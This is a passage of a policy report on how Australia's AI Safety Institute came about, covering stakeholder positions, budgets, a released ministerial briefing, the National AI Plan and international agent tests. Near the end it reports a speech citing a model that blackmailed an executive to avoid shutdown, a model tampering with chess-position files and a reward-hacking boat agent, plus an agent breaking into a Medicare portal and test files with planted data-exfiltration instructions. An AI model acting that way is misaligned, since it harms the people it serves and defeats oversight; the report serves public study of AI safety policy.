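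The ACTU did not object, and in *AI Plan puts workers at the centre* it still expected the Institute to help ensure that AI complies with the law. The Independent Education Union, which represents staff in non-government schools, wanted a "strong check" on misuse and workers "at the centre of AI decision-making", according to its *New AI Safety Institute will help make workplaces and schools safer*. Its immediate concern was schools that rush into AI pilots without consulting staff, which testing frontier models would not solve. By July 2026 the ACTU was supporting stronger measures. Its *Unions welcome PM's AI intervention* (2026) backed a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department and mandatory requirements for large AI data centres.

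The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) also supported the AI Safety Institute on 25 November. Co-director Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, said the new body would help protect Australians "from AI systems that cause harm", and mentioned scams, deepfakes and damage to privacy and consumer rights (UTS Human Technology Institute, 2025). Co-director Nicholas Davis thought practical guidance would give nervous companies the confidence to invest. He also wanted the designers to draw on the experience of the people most at risk when AI goes wrong, and to keep the AI Safety Institute "independent from vested interests", which would be hard to reconcile with the Business Council's shared funding.

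Santow's main example was Robodebt, a government scheme that issued debt notices using an automated calculation. He concluded from it that government should lead in developing and overseeing trustworthy technology. Two months earlier, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) had reported in *Submission to the Productivity Commission* that the government expected the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years but ended up paying $2.4 billion to the people affected. They acknowledged that Robodebt was not an AI system, because it relied on a fairly crude algorithm. The example therefore supports having a body that examines how agencies use software, but it does little for the campaign's case, because testing frontier models would not have exposed the scheme.

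The September submission also shows that an institute was not the centre's own priority. Its seven recommendations covered matters such as privacy reform, better-equipped regulators and a general law for high-risk AI, but did not include an AI safety institute. The closest was a proposal for regulators, departments or an outside expert body to collect evidence of AI harms.

Microsoft also welcomed the announcement, and one of its executives had already supported an institute at the 2024 Senate hearings. Mark Anderson, its national security officer in Australia, told Dudley-Nicholson in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* that independent and expert advice would be critical to making effective AI rules.

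### The Opposition's complaint

The Coalition criticised the government's record but not the idea of an institute. Alex Hawke, its spokesman on industry and innovation, told Information Age that the announcement "does not make up for Labor's dithering". He said AI needed national leadership and that the government was sending "mixed messages", partly because Husic, whom it had removed as industry minister, was still publicly calling for an AI Act.

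Hawke had good grounds for this. The government had proposed mandatory guardrails in 2024, and by November 2025 it had reportedly abandoned plans for a dedicated AI law, but it had not yet published a plan setting out what would replace them. It was therefore setting up an adviser on AI law before it had explained its own approach. Two months earlier, Michael Brennan, a former chair of the Productivity Commission, had said in UTS's *Australia needs regulatory certainty for artificial intelligence* (2025) that regulatory uncertainty makes long-term investment in AI riskier and could delay or distort capital spending.

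Later events strengthened the charge. The ADM+S Centre, which researches automated decision-making, pointed out in 2026 that the government had spent 15 months and $200,000 convening an expert body on AI, then scrapped it that February with little explanation. The centre also criticised ministers for relying on existing laws without acknowledging that this contradicted their earlier position.

The Coalition was in a weak position to complain about unclear policy, however, because it had not addressed either question before the May election. According to the Australian Government, the Coalition commented on the Senate committee's 13 recommendations on AI but offered no alternatives.

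Hawke also warned that AI must not become "a trojan horse for the union movement", and cited calls by Tim Ayres, a former union official, for unions to take part in discussions about AI in the economy. Unions did hope the Institute would give workers more say. But the government announced that its functions would be testing, advice, guidance and international cooperation, none of which gives unions new power over employers.

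### The case for existing regulators

The more substantial doubt was whether AI needs special rules at all. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic reform, expressed this doubt in an interim report in August 2025. Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI* reported that the commission urged the government to avoid heavy regulation aimed at AI and to fill any unavoidable gaps with technology-neutral law, which applies to a harm whatever tool causes it.

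An employer who discriminates against a job applicant already breaks the law, whether a manager or a program makes the choice, and the regulators who handle such cases know their fields. A second law on the same conduct could leave companies unsure which applies. The Productivity Commission added in *Regulating AI*, its submission on the guardrails, that rules written for a particular technology soon become outdated. It also thought regulators should compare AI with what happens without it, since AI can be an improvement without being free of risk. The Business Council gave the example of driverless vehicles, whose errors get attention although human drivers make far more. The Commission expected that Australia would often be a "regulation-taker", following rules that other countries set.

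The UTS centre partly agreed. Davis and colleagues thought technology-neutral law should be the default, but they also wanted a general law for high-risk AI, to supply common definitions and a way of assessing risk. They considered a review of all Australian law unnecessary. The Business Council wanted the government to finish a thorough review before legislating, but they thought it could look quickly at the areas of greatest risk and then legislate.

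They also objected that the Commission had estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over ten years but had given no comparable figure for harm. The centre's own estimate of the harm is rough. Australians lost more than $2 billion to scams in 2024, and losses rose by over 25% in early 2025, so the centre suggested that AI might cost them about $500 million a year. This attributes nearly all of the increase to AI. The centre's evidence about government agencies is better. Auditors found that the Australian Taxation Office had 43 AI models in use and had not completed data ethics assessments for 74% of them, although existing rules and oversight were supposed to be enough.

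The case for relying on existing regulators is weakest for general-purpose models. The Gradient Institute (2025), a research body that also tests AI, accepted that the Commission's approach can work for traditional technologies and some forms of AI. It argued that the approach fails for advanced AI because nobody can be sure how its capabilities will develop and because a single system has so many uses. Each regulator, such as those for medicines and banking, sees the products in its own field, and none has the job of examining the underlying model. Electronic Frontiers Australia objected that regulators who act after the event may be too late when a harm spreads quickly and unnoticed, and that some, including the privacy regulator, are already stretched. The government accepted that existing law was not enough for frontier companies when it proposed a separate regulator in November 2026.

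None of this is an argument against an advisory institute. Sector regulators need people who understand the models to deal with AI, and the National AI Plan gave the Institute that task. Neither the Commission nor the Business Council argued, as a sceptic could, that the same money would do more good if regulators hired the specialists themselves.

### Institute or binding rules

Outright opposition to an institute was marginal, and the clearest case was the Libertarian Party before the 2025 election. Hawke objected to delay and confusion, and the Commission objected to legislation. Two other groups were also arguing about the law. Digital Rights Watch's *Productivity Commission promotes big tech's regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025) attacked the Commission for proposing a pause on regulation, and Electronic Frontiers Australia's *EFA slams Trump-style AI deregulation*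 called the Commission's interim report a "free kick" to big technology companies.

The broad support is weaker evidence for the campaign than it looks, because each supporter could imagine the institute working on the problem they cared about. The table shows how much their expectations differed.

| Organisation | When it asked | What the institute should do | Binding AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australians for AI Safety | From 2024 | Test frontier models and concentrate on severe harm | Yes |
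| Business Council of Australia | From 2024 | Set technical standards and develop tests, with industry sharing the cost | Only if a review finds gaps |
| Electronic Frontiers Australia | March 2025 | Form one part of a legal framework that protects rights | Yes |
| UNICEF Australia | Before the announcement, by its own account | Protect children from harms such as deepfakes | No position in its statement |
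| Tech Policy Design Institute, Prevention United | Before the announcement, by the campaign's account | No details in the campaign's list | No details in the campaign's list |
| ACTU | Welcomed it in November 2025 | Hold developers to Australian law | Wanted "regulatory responses" |
| UTS Human Technology Institute | Welcomed it in November 2025 | Advise agencies and regulators, and guide business | Yes, for high-risk AI |

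## The government's position, from Seoul to the announcement

The government announced the Institute 18 months after the Seoul summit and has never fully explained the delay. The most likely explanation is that an institute was a low priority for Ed Husic, who spent his last two years as industry minister preparing binding rules for high-risk AI. His successors set those rules aside, and an institute then became their main new safety measure. Some of this is inference, because the Department has withheld Cabinet material that might confirm or correct it.

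### Husic's priority was rules

Husic's project began almost a year before Seoul. In June 2023 he announced two papers for consultation, one of which reviewed existing regulation in Australia and abroad and looked for gaps (*Safe and responsible AI*). The consultation drew more than 500 submissions. Responding to them in January 2024, Husic said that "the days of self-regulation are gone" (Husic 2024, *Press conference on action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*).

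Husic promised a voluntary safety standard that businesses could adopt quickly, and mandatory guardrails for companies that design, develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. The guardrails could require a company to test a product before and after release, be open about how it built the product and what it was for, and be accountable for its unintended behaviour. An expert group would advise on what counted as high-risk. He wanted the work done that year but declined to set a date.

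When a journalist asked how long the standards would take, Husic mentioned the safety institutes that the UK and the US had by then committed to. He added that Australia had a National AI Centre, which would lead the work on the voluntary standard. The Centre could not replace a team that tests frontier models, and Husic did not claim that it could.

His examples of risk help explain why an institute was not more prominent in his plans. He talked about driverless cars that did not work as promised and software that influences whom a company hires or fires. An institute modelled on Britain's would not have examined the recruitment software that Australian employers buy.

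Husic had also come home from Bletchley with an argument for regulation. Some of the biggest names in generative AI had told him there that governments would have to set the rules. He thought their motive was obvious, because they answer to shareholders and will not do anything out of line with their rivals. He was also already arguing on economic grounds that low trust was a "handbrake" on the uptake of AI. He used that argument to support regulation, while Ayres later used much the same one to support the Institute.

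The Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced that the expert group advising Husic on the guardrails would sit until 30 June 2024 while the government considered longer-term arrangements. The group appears to have continued until September. In August 2024, three months after Seoul, Australians for AI Safety complained that Husic had still not said how Australia would approach an institute. Pocock objected that the minister kept creating temporary advisory bodies and had taken no steps towards a lasting one.

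That September Husic published the guardrails proposal and gave the public four weeks to comment. He said the voluntary standard would give businesses practical steps for finding and managing risks in the meantime. In January 2025 he said the mandatory rules were in the final stages of development, according to a question the ABC radio presenter Sabra Lane later asked Ayres. By late March the government had paused the work, and Electronic Frontiers Australia was protesting.

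He does not appear to have ever ruled out an institute. But nothing signed at Seoul set a deadline, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had presented joining the International Network as Australia's response to the summit. A minister could reasonably have thought this was enough for the time being.

### What the budgets paid for

The May 2024 budget, released a week before the Seoul summit, contained an AI package of about $40 million. According to the technology news site InnovationAus, $21.6 million over four years would pay to move the National AI Centre out of CSIRO and into the Department, and $15.7 million over two years would fund policy development, regulation and engagement. InnovationAus did not list a safety institute in the package.

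The $21.6 million also covered a new body. Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reports that, according to the budget papers, the money was to "establish and reshape" the Centre and an AI advisory body. The advisory body was presumably the longer-term arrangement the government had been considering for its expert group. Its members would have given independent advice from outside government, including from industry and civil society. So when Australia endorsed the creation of AI safety institutes at Seoul, it had just funded a permanent advisory panel instead, with no stated role in testing models.

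Much of the pressure on Husic to spend more came from people who wanted money for Australian companies. InnovationAus' *Husic defends govt's track record on AI investment* reported that, on the day he launched the guardrails proposal, he defended the government's record and said millions of dollars were available to local firms willing to "step up". It compared Australia with Canada, which had invested $2.7 billion in its national AI capability, and with South Korea and Singapore, which had set aside $10.4 billion and $1.1 billion. An institute would have cost a small fraction of any of these sums, but it would not have met the demand for funding for local companies.

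Pocock had asked the government to fund a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget, but the March 2025 budget does not seem to have done so. Two weeks later The Strategist was still urging the government to create an institute, and the government says the Institute's funding came from the December 2025 budget update, the Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook (MYEFO).

Labor did not take up the idea in the election campaign that followed, either. Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025) later described the Institute as fulfilling a promise that Labor made before the election. If so, the promise must have been the one made in Seoul, because three days before the vote Australians for AI Safety gave Labor only a question mark on its scorecard.

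### The new ministers

Ayres and Charlton took over the subject in May 2025. Early in the term Ayres promised a national AI plan by the end of the year, which gave him a reason to settle what the government would do about safety. At the press conference on 25 November, he said officials had worked on the Institute "over the course of the last few months" to get it right. The phrase is vague but probably refers to the period after the election. If so, the government gave no public sign of preparing an institute for about a year after Seoul.

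The new ministers also dropped the advisory body that the 2024 budget had funded. Startup Daily reported on 11 December 2025 that the Department had confirmed this in written answers to a Senate committee. The ADM+S Centre later dated the decision to two months after that report. The Institute took over part of the advisory body's purpose, as a permanent source of expert advice on AI, but it hires public servants rather than the outsiders who would have sat on the body. Academics, companies and community groups now have a say only when the Institute consults them.

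In *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, Lane asked Ayres (2025) about Husic's mandatory rules. Ayres said he was "building on the work" that Husic and his colleagues had done in the previous term. He called the Institute an important component of the government's approach and did not say what had become of the rules. His claim of continuity is partly fair, since Husic was the minister when Australia accepted the Seoul documents and joined the network. But most of Husic's work in that term had gone into the guardrails, and a week after the interview the government published a plan that made existing law the foundation of its approach.

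### The briefing of 24 November

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) includes a briefing to Ayres on the decision, copied to Charlton. The head of the Technology and Digital Policy Division cleared it on 24 November 2025, the day before ministers announced the Institute, and the Department later released part of it under freedom of information law. The government had already made its decision, and the only legible recommendation is that Ayres note how the Department planned to set the Institute up. Officials wanted his response by 8 December, almost two weeks after the announcement. The briefing is therefore a poor guide to why ministers chose an institute.

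It is a better guide to what officials thought the Institute was for. The objective in the attached work plan is a "trusted, technically rigorous capability" inside the Department to monitor and test AI and share information about its "emerging" capabilities, risks and harms. The objective does not single out severe risks from frontier models, although officials wanted technical experts hired first to begin assessing such models. Parts of the work had already started, including the foundations for monitoring risks and harms and the team that deals with other countries on AI safety.

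Officials linked the Institute to the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Declaration and the Paris Statement, all of which Australia had signed. They wrote that the announcement would "reaffirm" a commitment to work with other countries on AI safety. This was more accurate than what Charlton told reporters the next day, because the officials claimed only a commitment to collaborate, not one to build an institute.

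The briefing also describes the Institute's role in domestic policy. Officials wrote that the National AI Plan would set out the government's position on regulating AI, and called the Institute "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach". The Institute does not regulate anyone, so this description is odd unless the approach was to leave the law largely to existing regulators and give them better advice. The plan confirmed a week later that this was the approach.

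Ayres's office had been preparing the publicity for several days. On 20 and 21 November, at its request, the Department supplied a draft media release, draft talking points and a list of stakeholders who might be interested in the Institute. The work plan also mentions "holding lines", prepared answers for use before an announcement. Officials noted that the announcement date fell in National AI Week and coincided with an AI event held at the National Press Club by the Australian Industry Group, an employers' association. The briefing does not reproduce the stakeholder list or show whether Good Ancestors or any other advocate was on it.

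The Department blacked out much of the rest. In a version it released in 2026, it labelled most of the gaps with the section of the Freedom of Information Act that it relied on:

- It withheld one of the opening key points, and most of a sentence about the announcement, under the exemption for Cabinet deliberations and decisions. Only the end of that sentence is legible: "and advice from your office".
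- It withheld several passages as officials' deliberations. They include the attachment that described the approach Ayres was supposed to note, and apparently a second recommendation, because the form has two places for him to respond and only one legible request.
- It withheld other material on national security grounds, including a passage straight after a sentence about security checks and conflicts of interest among recruits.

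Some of the work plan's entries on risks and dependencies are also missing. The legible text does not give the date of any Cabinet decision, the reasons for it, the alternatives ministers considered or the cost. The officials listed only the National AI Centre and two other parts of the Department as consulted. Such a short list is unsurprising in a paper about setting up a team, and it does not show who influenced the decision.

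### The announcement

On 25 November, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025) gave the Institute the job of evaluating emerging AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting "timely actions" against risks. The Institute would also advise where legislation might need updating, coordinate action across the government, carry out technical assessments and publish research. Ayres called it the government's "hub of AI safety expertise" and said there were "two sides to this coin", the opportunities of AI and its malign uses. The ministers named deepfake pornography, apps that generate fake nude images and online stalking tools as harms the government was already acting on. They did not mention weapons or loss of human control.

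The release does not mention Seoul either. The claim that Australia had promised an institute came from the ministers' spoken remarks. Ayres told Lane that "we signed up to an Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in 2024 in Seoul", while at the press conference he said Australia had joined a network "to deliver our own". The UTS Human Technology Institute, which welcomed the announcement, interpreted the 2024 commitment as a commitment to join the International Network.

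At the press conference, Charlton said the Institute would scan for emerging risks and work with departments and agencies on the best way to reduce them. He said the government wanted a standing team because "any rules that we put in place today" would "unquestionably be out of date" in six or twelve months, whereas the Institute would keep learning. Ayres similarly said the government would get the best advice "not just in 2025, but as an enduring commitment".

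Ayres's account of months of preparation is only partly consistent with the Department's papers. Officials told him that planning for the Institute's structure, computer systems and recruitment was "well-progressed", but their work plan for the week of the announcement included setting up a project board, forming a project management team and writing the establishment plan. Both could be accurate if the earlier months went into policy and design, and the practical work had barely begun. Ayres expected the Institute to be running early in 2026. Officials allowed until the end of April for the Institute's own testing of frontier models.

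Ayres would not give a budget, saying he had learned as a new minister to leave such figures to the Treasurer and the Finance Minister, but he promised that the Institute would have enough money to do its job properly. A journalist then asked about a union survey in which finance workers worried that employers were introducing AI without guardrails. Ayres replied that Australians were apprehensive about AI but also keen users of it, and that workplaces would deal with the change through the industrial relations system. He did not present the Institute as a solution, although the ACTU welcomed it that day as a way to hold developers to account.

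### The National AI Plan

The government published the National AI Plan on 2 December. Its third goal is to keep Australians safe, and Ayres and his colleagues presented the Institute as part of that goal when announcing the plan. In the relevant chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources starts from the position that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Agencies and regulators are still responsible for harms in their own fields because they are "best placed" to assess how people use AI there and adjust the rules. The Institute exists "to support this approach".

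The chapter gives the Institute two subjects, upstream risks and downstream harms. Upstream risks are features of a model, or of how its developer built and trained it, that can create or amplify harm. Downstream harms are the effects people experience when someone uses an AI system. The Institute produces its own technical findings on upstream risks and shares them with other agencies and countries. It mostly helps others act on downstream harms, by monitoring and analysing them and informing ministers and regulators so that they can respond consistently.

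Regulators are also supposed to report gaps in the law to the Institute, so it collects problems that no single regulator can solve. The Department did not say who would have to act on a reported gap, or by when. It promised that the Institute would consult unions, business and researchers, and would publish safety research for industry and academia.

Other agencies are mainly responsible for some of the most serious risks. The Department of Home Affairs leads policy on AI and national security, and it coordinates a group on AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms), a field directly relevant to biological weapons. The plan assigns national security agencies to work with foreign partners on threats such as the prospect of artificial general intelligence. A major AI incident would fall under the government's existing crisis arrangements. The campaign expected the Institute to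 lead on catastrophic risk, but the Institute's role in these areas is small or undefined.

The chapter also lists what the government was doing about AI without a general law. Treasury had reviewed consumer law and found that Australians have the same protections for AI products as for other purchases, with only minor points to clarify. The medicines regulator had led a review of the rules on software in medical devices. The government had made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent and had ruled out a copyright exception for mining text and data. The plan added that the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

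### The government's reasoning and the main objection to it

A minister defending this approach would begin, as the Productivity Commission did, with existing laws and the regulators who know their own fields. Those regulators lack early knowledge of what the newest models can do, and Parliament cannot supply it because the models change faster than it can legislate. A permanent team of specialists can test each new generation, warn the responsible regulators, and tell ministers when the law has a real gap. The government can then pass a narrow law for a known problem without imposing a broad one on companies whose uses of AI are mostly harmless. When it answered the Senate inquiry in April 2026, the Australian Government described the Institute's role in the same way, as helping ministers, agencies and regulators ensure that the law keeps pace with AI.

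This is a reasonable case for having an institute, but a weaker one for having an institute instead of binding rules. In the week before the plan appeared, Charlton's remark about rules going out of date sounded like an argument for the latter. Detailed technical rules do date quickly, and a law listing the approved tests of 2025 would have needed constant revision. But a duty to test a product before release does not specify the test, so it can outlast many generations of models. Husic had suggested such a duty in January 2024, and had also pointed out that medicines and airlines keep improving under strict regulation.

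Charlton later adopted much of this argument. *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language report, summarises a speech he gave in Sydney on 8 October 2026. He still maintained that detailed rules become obsolete as models change, but he added that voluntary codes are often too weak when companies are under competitive pressure. He proposed that the government set a standard for how companies manage risk, and that each company be responsible for finding, testing and reporting the risks of its own systems. He compared this with the regulation of workplace safety, critical infrastructure, banks and parts of aviation. All of those regimes existed in November 2025, so the government could have proposed the same design then.

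The objection also concerns what happens after the Institute gives a warning. Its staff might learn within weeks that a new model has a dangerous ability, and a regulator can act on the warning if an existing law covers the problem. Otherwise, ministers still have to agree on a bill and get it through Parliament, and good advice shortens only part of that process. The government's record is not encouraging, since it took 18 months to announce the Institute, which required no legislation. In expert reactions collected by Scimex (2025), Babak Abedin of Macquarie University's business school called the plan important but overdue and asked for "faster, more decisive action". Jay, the software engineer who had written to the Senate inquiry, complained in 2026 that the Institute's slow start did not match the size of the risks.

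The government can argue that it kept its promise to intervene, because on 10 November 2026, less than a year after the plan, it proposed binding duties for frontier companies. According to Piper Alderman, these include a duty to respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes, which directly addresses Charlton's original worry. But the proposal came five months after an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare data portal. On the same day as the proposal, the government released the recommendations of its review of that incident and criticised the disclosure as inadequate.

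## What the Institute was told to work on

Under the National AI Plan, the Institute is to work on both upstream risks and downstream harms. The campaign had wanted a narrower mission focused on severe risks from frontier models, as Alexander Saeri said on the day of the announcement. Many other supporters cared more about harms that people already suffer. The government has not said publicly how the Institute should divide its time between the two.

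### Severe risks or present harms

In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave in Sydney on 7 July 2026, Charlton made the best argument for concentrating on severe risks, although he wants the government to deal with both kinds. He said governments have to assess frontier risks before they can fully prove them, because it may be too late to prevent the harm by the time the evidence is undeniable. A consumer regulator can learn from complaints, since each one usually concerns a limited harm and helps prevent the next. That method doesn't work if the first clear evidence is a biological attack. Michael Noetel's point that other agencies already deal with current AI risks strengthens the case, since none of them had the job of testing frontier models.

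The University of Sydney law professor Kimberlee Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, listed harms that Australians already experience, including apps that generate fake nude images, more sophisticated scams, cloned voices, and chatbots that have isolated teenagers. These harms depend on local conditions that foreign institutes have little reason to study. British testers can find out whether a new model gives dangerous advice on biology and share the result with Australia, but they will not examine how an Australian agency uses the model to assess welfare claims. Their government has also told them not to focus on bias.

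Weatherall was also worried about agents that nobody yet knows how to control, and she did not ask the Institute to abandon frontier work. But the next steps she called promising were a legal digital duty of care, which would help with some online harms, and measures for people who lack digital access. An advisory institute can deliver neither. For many present harms, the government lacks laws, or money for regulators, more than it lacks technical knowledge. But the Institute's testers could make a real difference where a regulator has the power to act but cannot tell how a product works.

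Consumer harm and catastrophic risk overlap most in AI agents. The OpenAI agent that broke into a Medicare data portal in June 2026 caused a familiar kind of security breach, but it also did the sort of thing that people worried about loss of control had predicted. A team that studied only catastrophes might have dismissed the incident as too small, while one that studied only consumer harm might have missed what it implied about the next generation of models. Much of the software for testing whether an agent leaks a customer's password can also test whether it will help a hacker.

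Most of the specialists Good Ancestors polled preferred a combined mission, but that requires a wider range of expertise. *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, a newsletter article, called the choice of risks "fairly consequential" for a body with a modest budget and no real powers. A biologist who can judge whether a model would help someone make a virus has little to add on scams, so a small team has to decide whom to hire. Charlton said, reasonably, that neither kind of risk should crowd out the other, but that does not settle the hiring question. The case for combining is good for agents and cyber attacks but much weaker for weapons, where the expertise is separate and Australia can probably rely more on its allies.

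### How the government described the job

Officials and ministers described the mission in at least five documents, each for a different reader.

| Document | On severe risks | On present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' briefing to Ayres, 24 November 2025 | Hire technical experts first, so that they can begin assessing frontier models | Foundations for monitoring risks and harms already under way |
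| Ministers' release, 25 November 2025 | Evaluate "emerging AI capabilities", with no example of a severe harm | Deepfake pornography, apps that generate fake nude images, online stalking tools |
| National AI Plan, 2 December 2025 | Produce technical findings on upstream risks | Monitor downstream harms so that other agencies can act |
| Advertisement for the head of research and testing | Weapons misuse, cyber capabilities, loss of control, influence | "Emerging risks and harms", with no examples |
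| The Institute's website, 2026 | Research on frontier models, including agents | Monitor effects on families, communities and businesses |

The clearest commitment to severe risks is in the recruitment papers. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised for a Head of AI Safety Research and Testing who would assess the misuse of frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with "enhanced cyber capabilities" and "loss-of-control scenarios". The job also covered risks to the integrity of information and broader risks from the spread of general-purpose systems. The Department wanted someone who had led research on frontier models and understood their risks deeply, but did not ask for knowledge of scams, discrimination or online safety.

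Researchers with those skills tend to want frontier work, so the Department had a reason to emphasise it in the advertisement. The advertisement is still better evidence than a press release, because the people an agency hires largely determine what it can do.

The Australian AI Safety Institute lists three goals on its website: to test new models and applications, to help regulators and agencies respond to emerging risks and harms, and to shape AI development and international rules in Australia's interests. The goals do not give priority to either severe risks or present harms, but the details focus more on frontier AI. The Institute names as technical partners the Australian Signals Directorate, which is the government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, CSIRO, and the wider intelligence community. It names no consumer, privacy or online safety regulator. It writes that it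 "will gain" insights from monitoring harms, which suggests this work had produced little when the page was published.

Ministers had reversed this order when they addressed the public in November. The AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Australia forms new institute to strengthen AI safety* reported that, besides the harms in their release, they promised guidance for businesses and the public through the National AI Centre. The government talked more about frontier models to more technical audiences. The wording alone therefore cannot show which subject comes first, and the Institute's work is a better guide.

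### The joint tests

The Institute's website lists joint tests of evaluation methods by members of the International Network, all of which took place before the Institute existed. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, counted three published exercises, and the Department dates the latest to July 2025, four months before ministers announced the Institute. In the two most recent, the Department drew on researchers from CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence, Mileva Security Labs and the University of New South Wales.

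According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the February 2025 exercise examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) explains that Australia ran its own tests in Mandarin Chinese, and Japan in Japanese, to see whether the computing environment affected the results. This check was a modest but useful contribution, because two governments cannot compare findings if a model behaves differently on each government's computers.

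The July exercise tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and one on cyber security, led by the UK. The fraud and leakage strand used 158 tasks, half on each subject, in English and eight other languages. The testers wrote simulated tools, so that an agent could appear to send money or read a file without affecting anyone. They gave the agents three kinds of task:

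- The user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passes only if it refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file that the agent opens contains a planted instruction, for example to send private data to a stranger. The agent passes if it does not carry out the planted instruction, and fails if it refuses the user's legitimate request.
- The request is innocent but vague or risky, such as posting a batch of messages when one of them contains a password. The agent passes if it finishes without causing harm, or asks for clarification where it needs more information.

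Two models acted as agents, and two others marked the agents' work. People then marked the same work, and the testers measured how often the models' marks differed from the human marks. That rate matters to any institute with a small staff, which can test many models only if it can trust software to do much of the marking.

Seah and colleagues warned that the results for particular models were not the main purpose, and they called the models only A, B, C and D, so nobody can use the exercise to judge a product. They also found that agents sometimes mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them. Two members, the institutes of Singapore and South Korea, followed this up on their own with a test that covered 12 routine tasks, including employee onboarding and web navigation, and five categories of leak (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).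 As far as is publicly known, Australia's Institute has not published a comparable test.

The subjects of the joint tests are also a weaker guide to Australia's priorities than they seem. Adan and colleagues distinguish between deciding what to test, running the models, and supplying tasks or translations to a framework that someone else controls. In the three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent test and translated data into Kiswahili, but no document shows it running a model. Australia did more than that in the Mandarin tests. But Singapore, Japan and the UK led both recent exercises, so other countries largely chose to test for fraud, data leaks and cyber attacks.

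The Institute contributed to the network's later guidance on automated evaluation, published on 24 July 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) gives practical advice on choosing existing tests and checking detailed results for errors. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents, expert assessments and studies of human uplift, which testers depend on to judge whether a model could help with a weapon or evade control. The guidance will help anyone who evaluates language models at scale, whether for catastrophic risks or for customer service.

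### The agreement with the British institute

Charlton and Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two countries' institutes in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a partnership to share information on frontier capabilities and research findings, develop good practice in evaluation, and possibly exchange staff. Cyber attacks are the only specific danger it discusses. British officials linked the agreement to new research from the UK institute showing that AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable in complex attacks.

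Australia and the UK already had a separate agreement on present harms. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* notes that their 2024 memorandum on online safety covers child safety, age checks, gender-based violence and the harms of generative AI. The agreement between the institutes therefore does not have to cover those subjects, and its focus on frontier AI is weaker evidence that they are being neglected than it first appears. The agreement will still shape what Australian staff learn, because the British institute is the more experienced partner. Charlton listed that institute's priorities as cyber misuse, dual-use science, autonomous systems, human influence and the resilience of society. Australian staff who use its tests and spend time in its offices will probably adopt those priorities.

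Australia signed a similar agreement with Canada that month. Charlton said both agreements would give the Institute access to shared testing methods, expertise and intelligence on the risks of advanced AI. If the Institute receives the methods as promised, it could begin its own tests without spending a year designing them.

### The July forum

The Institute became operational on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch. Five weeks later, Charlton gave his fullest account of its work at the AI Safety Forum. He divided AI safety into two "horizons". The near-term horizon covers chatbots used by children, AI in medical devices, surveillance of workers, and automated decisions about welfare payments. He described this as the work of consumer protection and regulation. The frontier horizon covers agents that act with less human supervision, the spread of dangerous biological knowledge, chatbots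 that influence millions of people at once, and above all misalignment, when a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

He then said his focus that day was the frontier and the institution the government had built to help understand it. On this account, existing regulators deal mainly with present harms, while the Institute mainly studies frontier risks and shares its findings with those regulators. That is close to what Saeri and Noetel had asked for, although the Institute's formal goals are broader.

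Charlton illustrated misalignment with three experiments. In a 2016 test by OpenAI, a system trained to score points in a boat-racing game learnt to circle a lagoon hitting targets instead of finishing the race. In a later test, a model that was losing to a strong chess program altered the files recording the pieces' positions. In the third, a model ran the email account of a fictional company and, in 96% of trials, produced a blackmail threat against an executive who planned to shut it down. Charlton acknowledged that the researchers had deliberately engineered the last scenario and that nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test. The Australian Institute ran none of these experiments, so they support the case for testing in general but provide little evidence of what an additional Australian team would find.

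He also said that the Institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners within its first month. He did not name the models, the partners or the dangers it was testing for, and the Institute does not appear to have published any results. Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young reported in *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia* that Ed Husic welcomed the news but thought the government had wasted time. "We just let 12 months waltz right on past us", he told Sky News.

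Kate Conroy, the philosopher whom the government had appointed in May to head the Institute, gave a broader account. Weatherall, who described the forum a few days later, wrote that Conroy planned to work on both frontier risks and immediate harms, with attention to the most marginalised and vulnerable people. Weatherall favours that approach and gave it only one sentence, and Charlton had said that he was speaking about only one of his two horizons, so he and Conroy may not disagree. But Conroy decides what her staff work on, and her plan would need people with skills that the Department had not asked for when it advertised for its head of research.

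### Research on agents that interact

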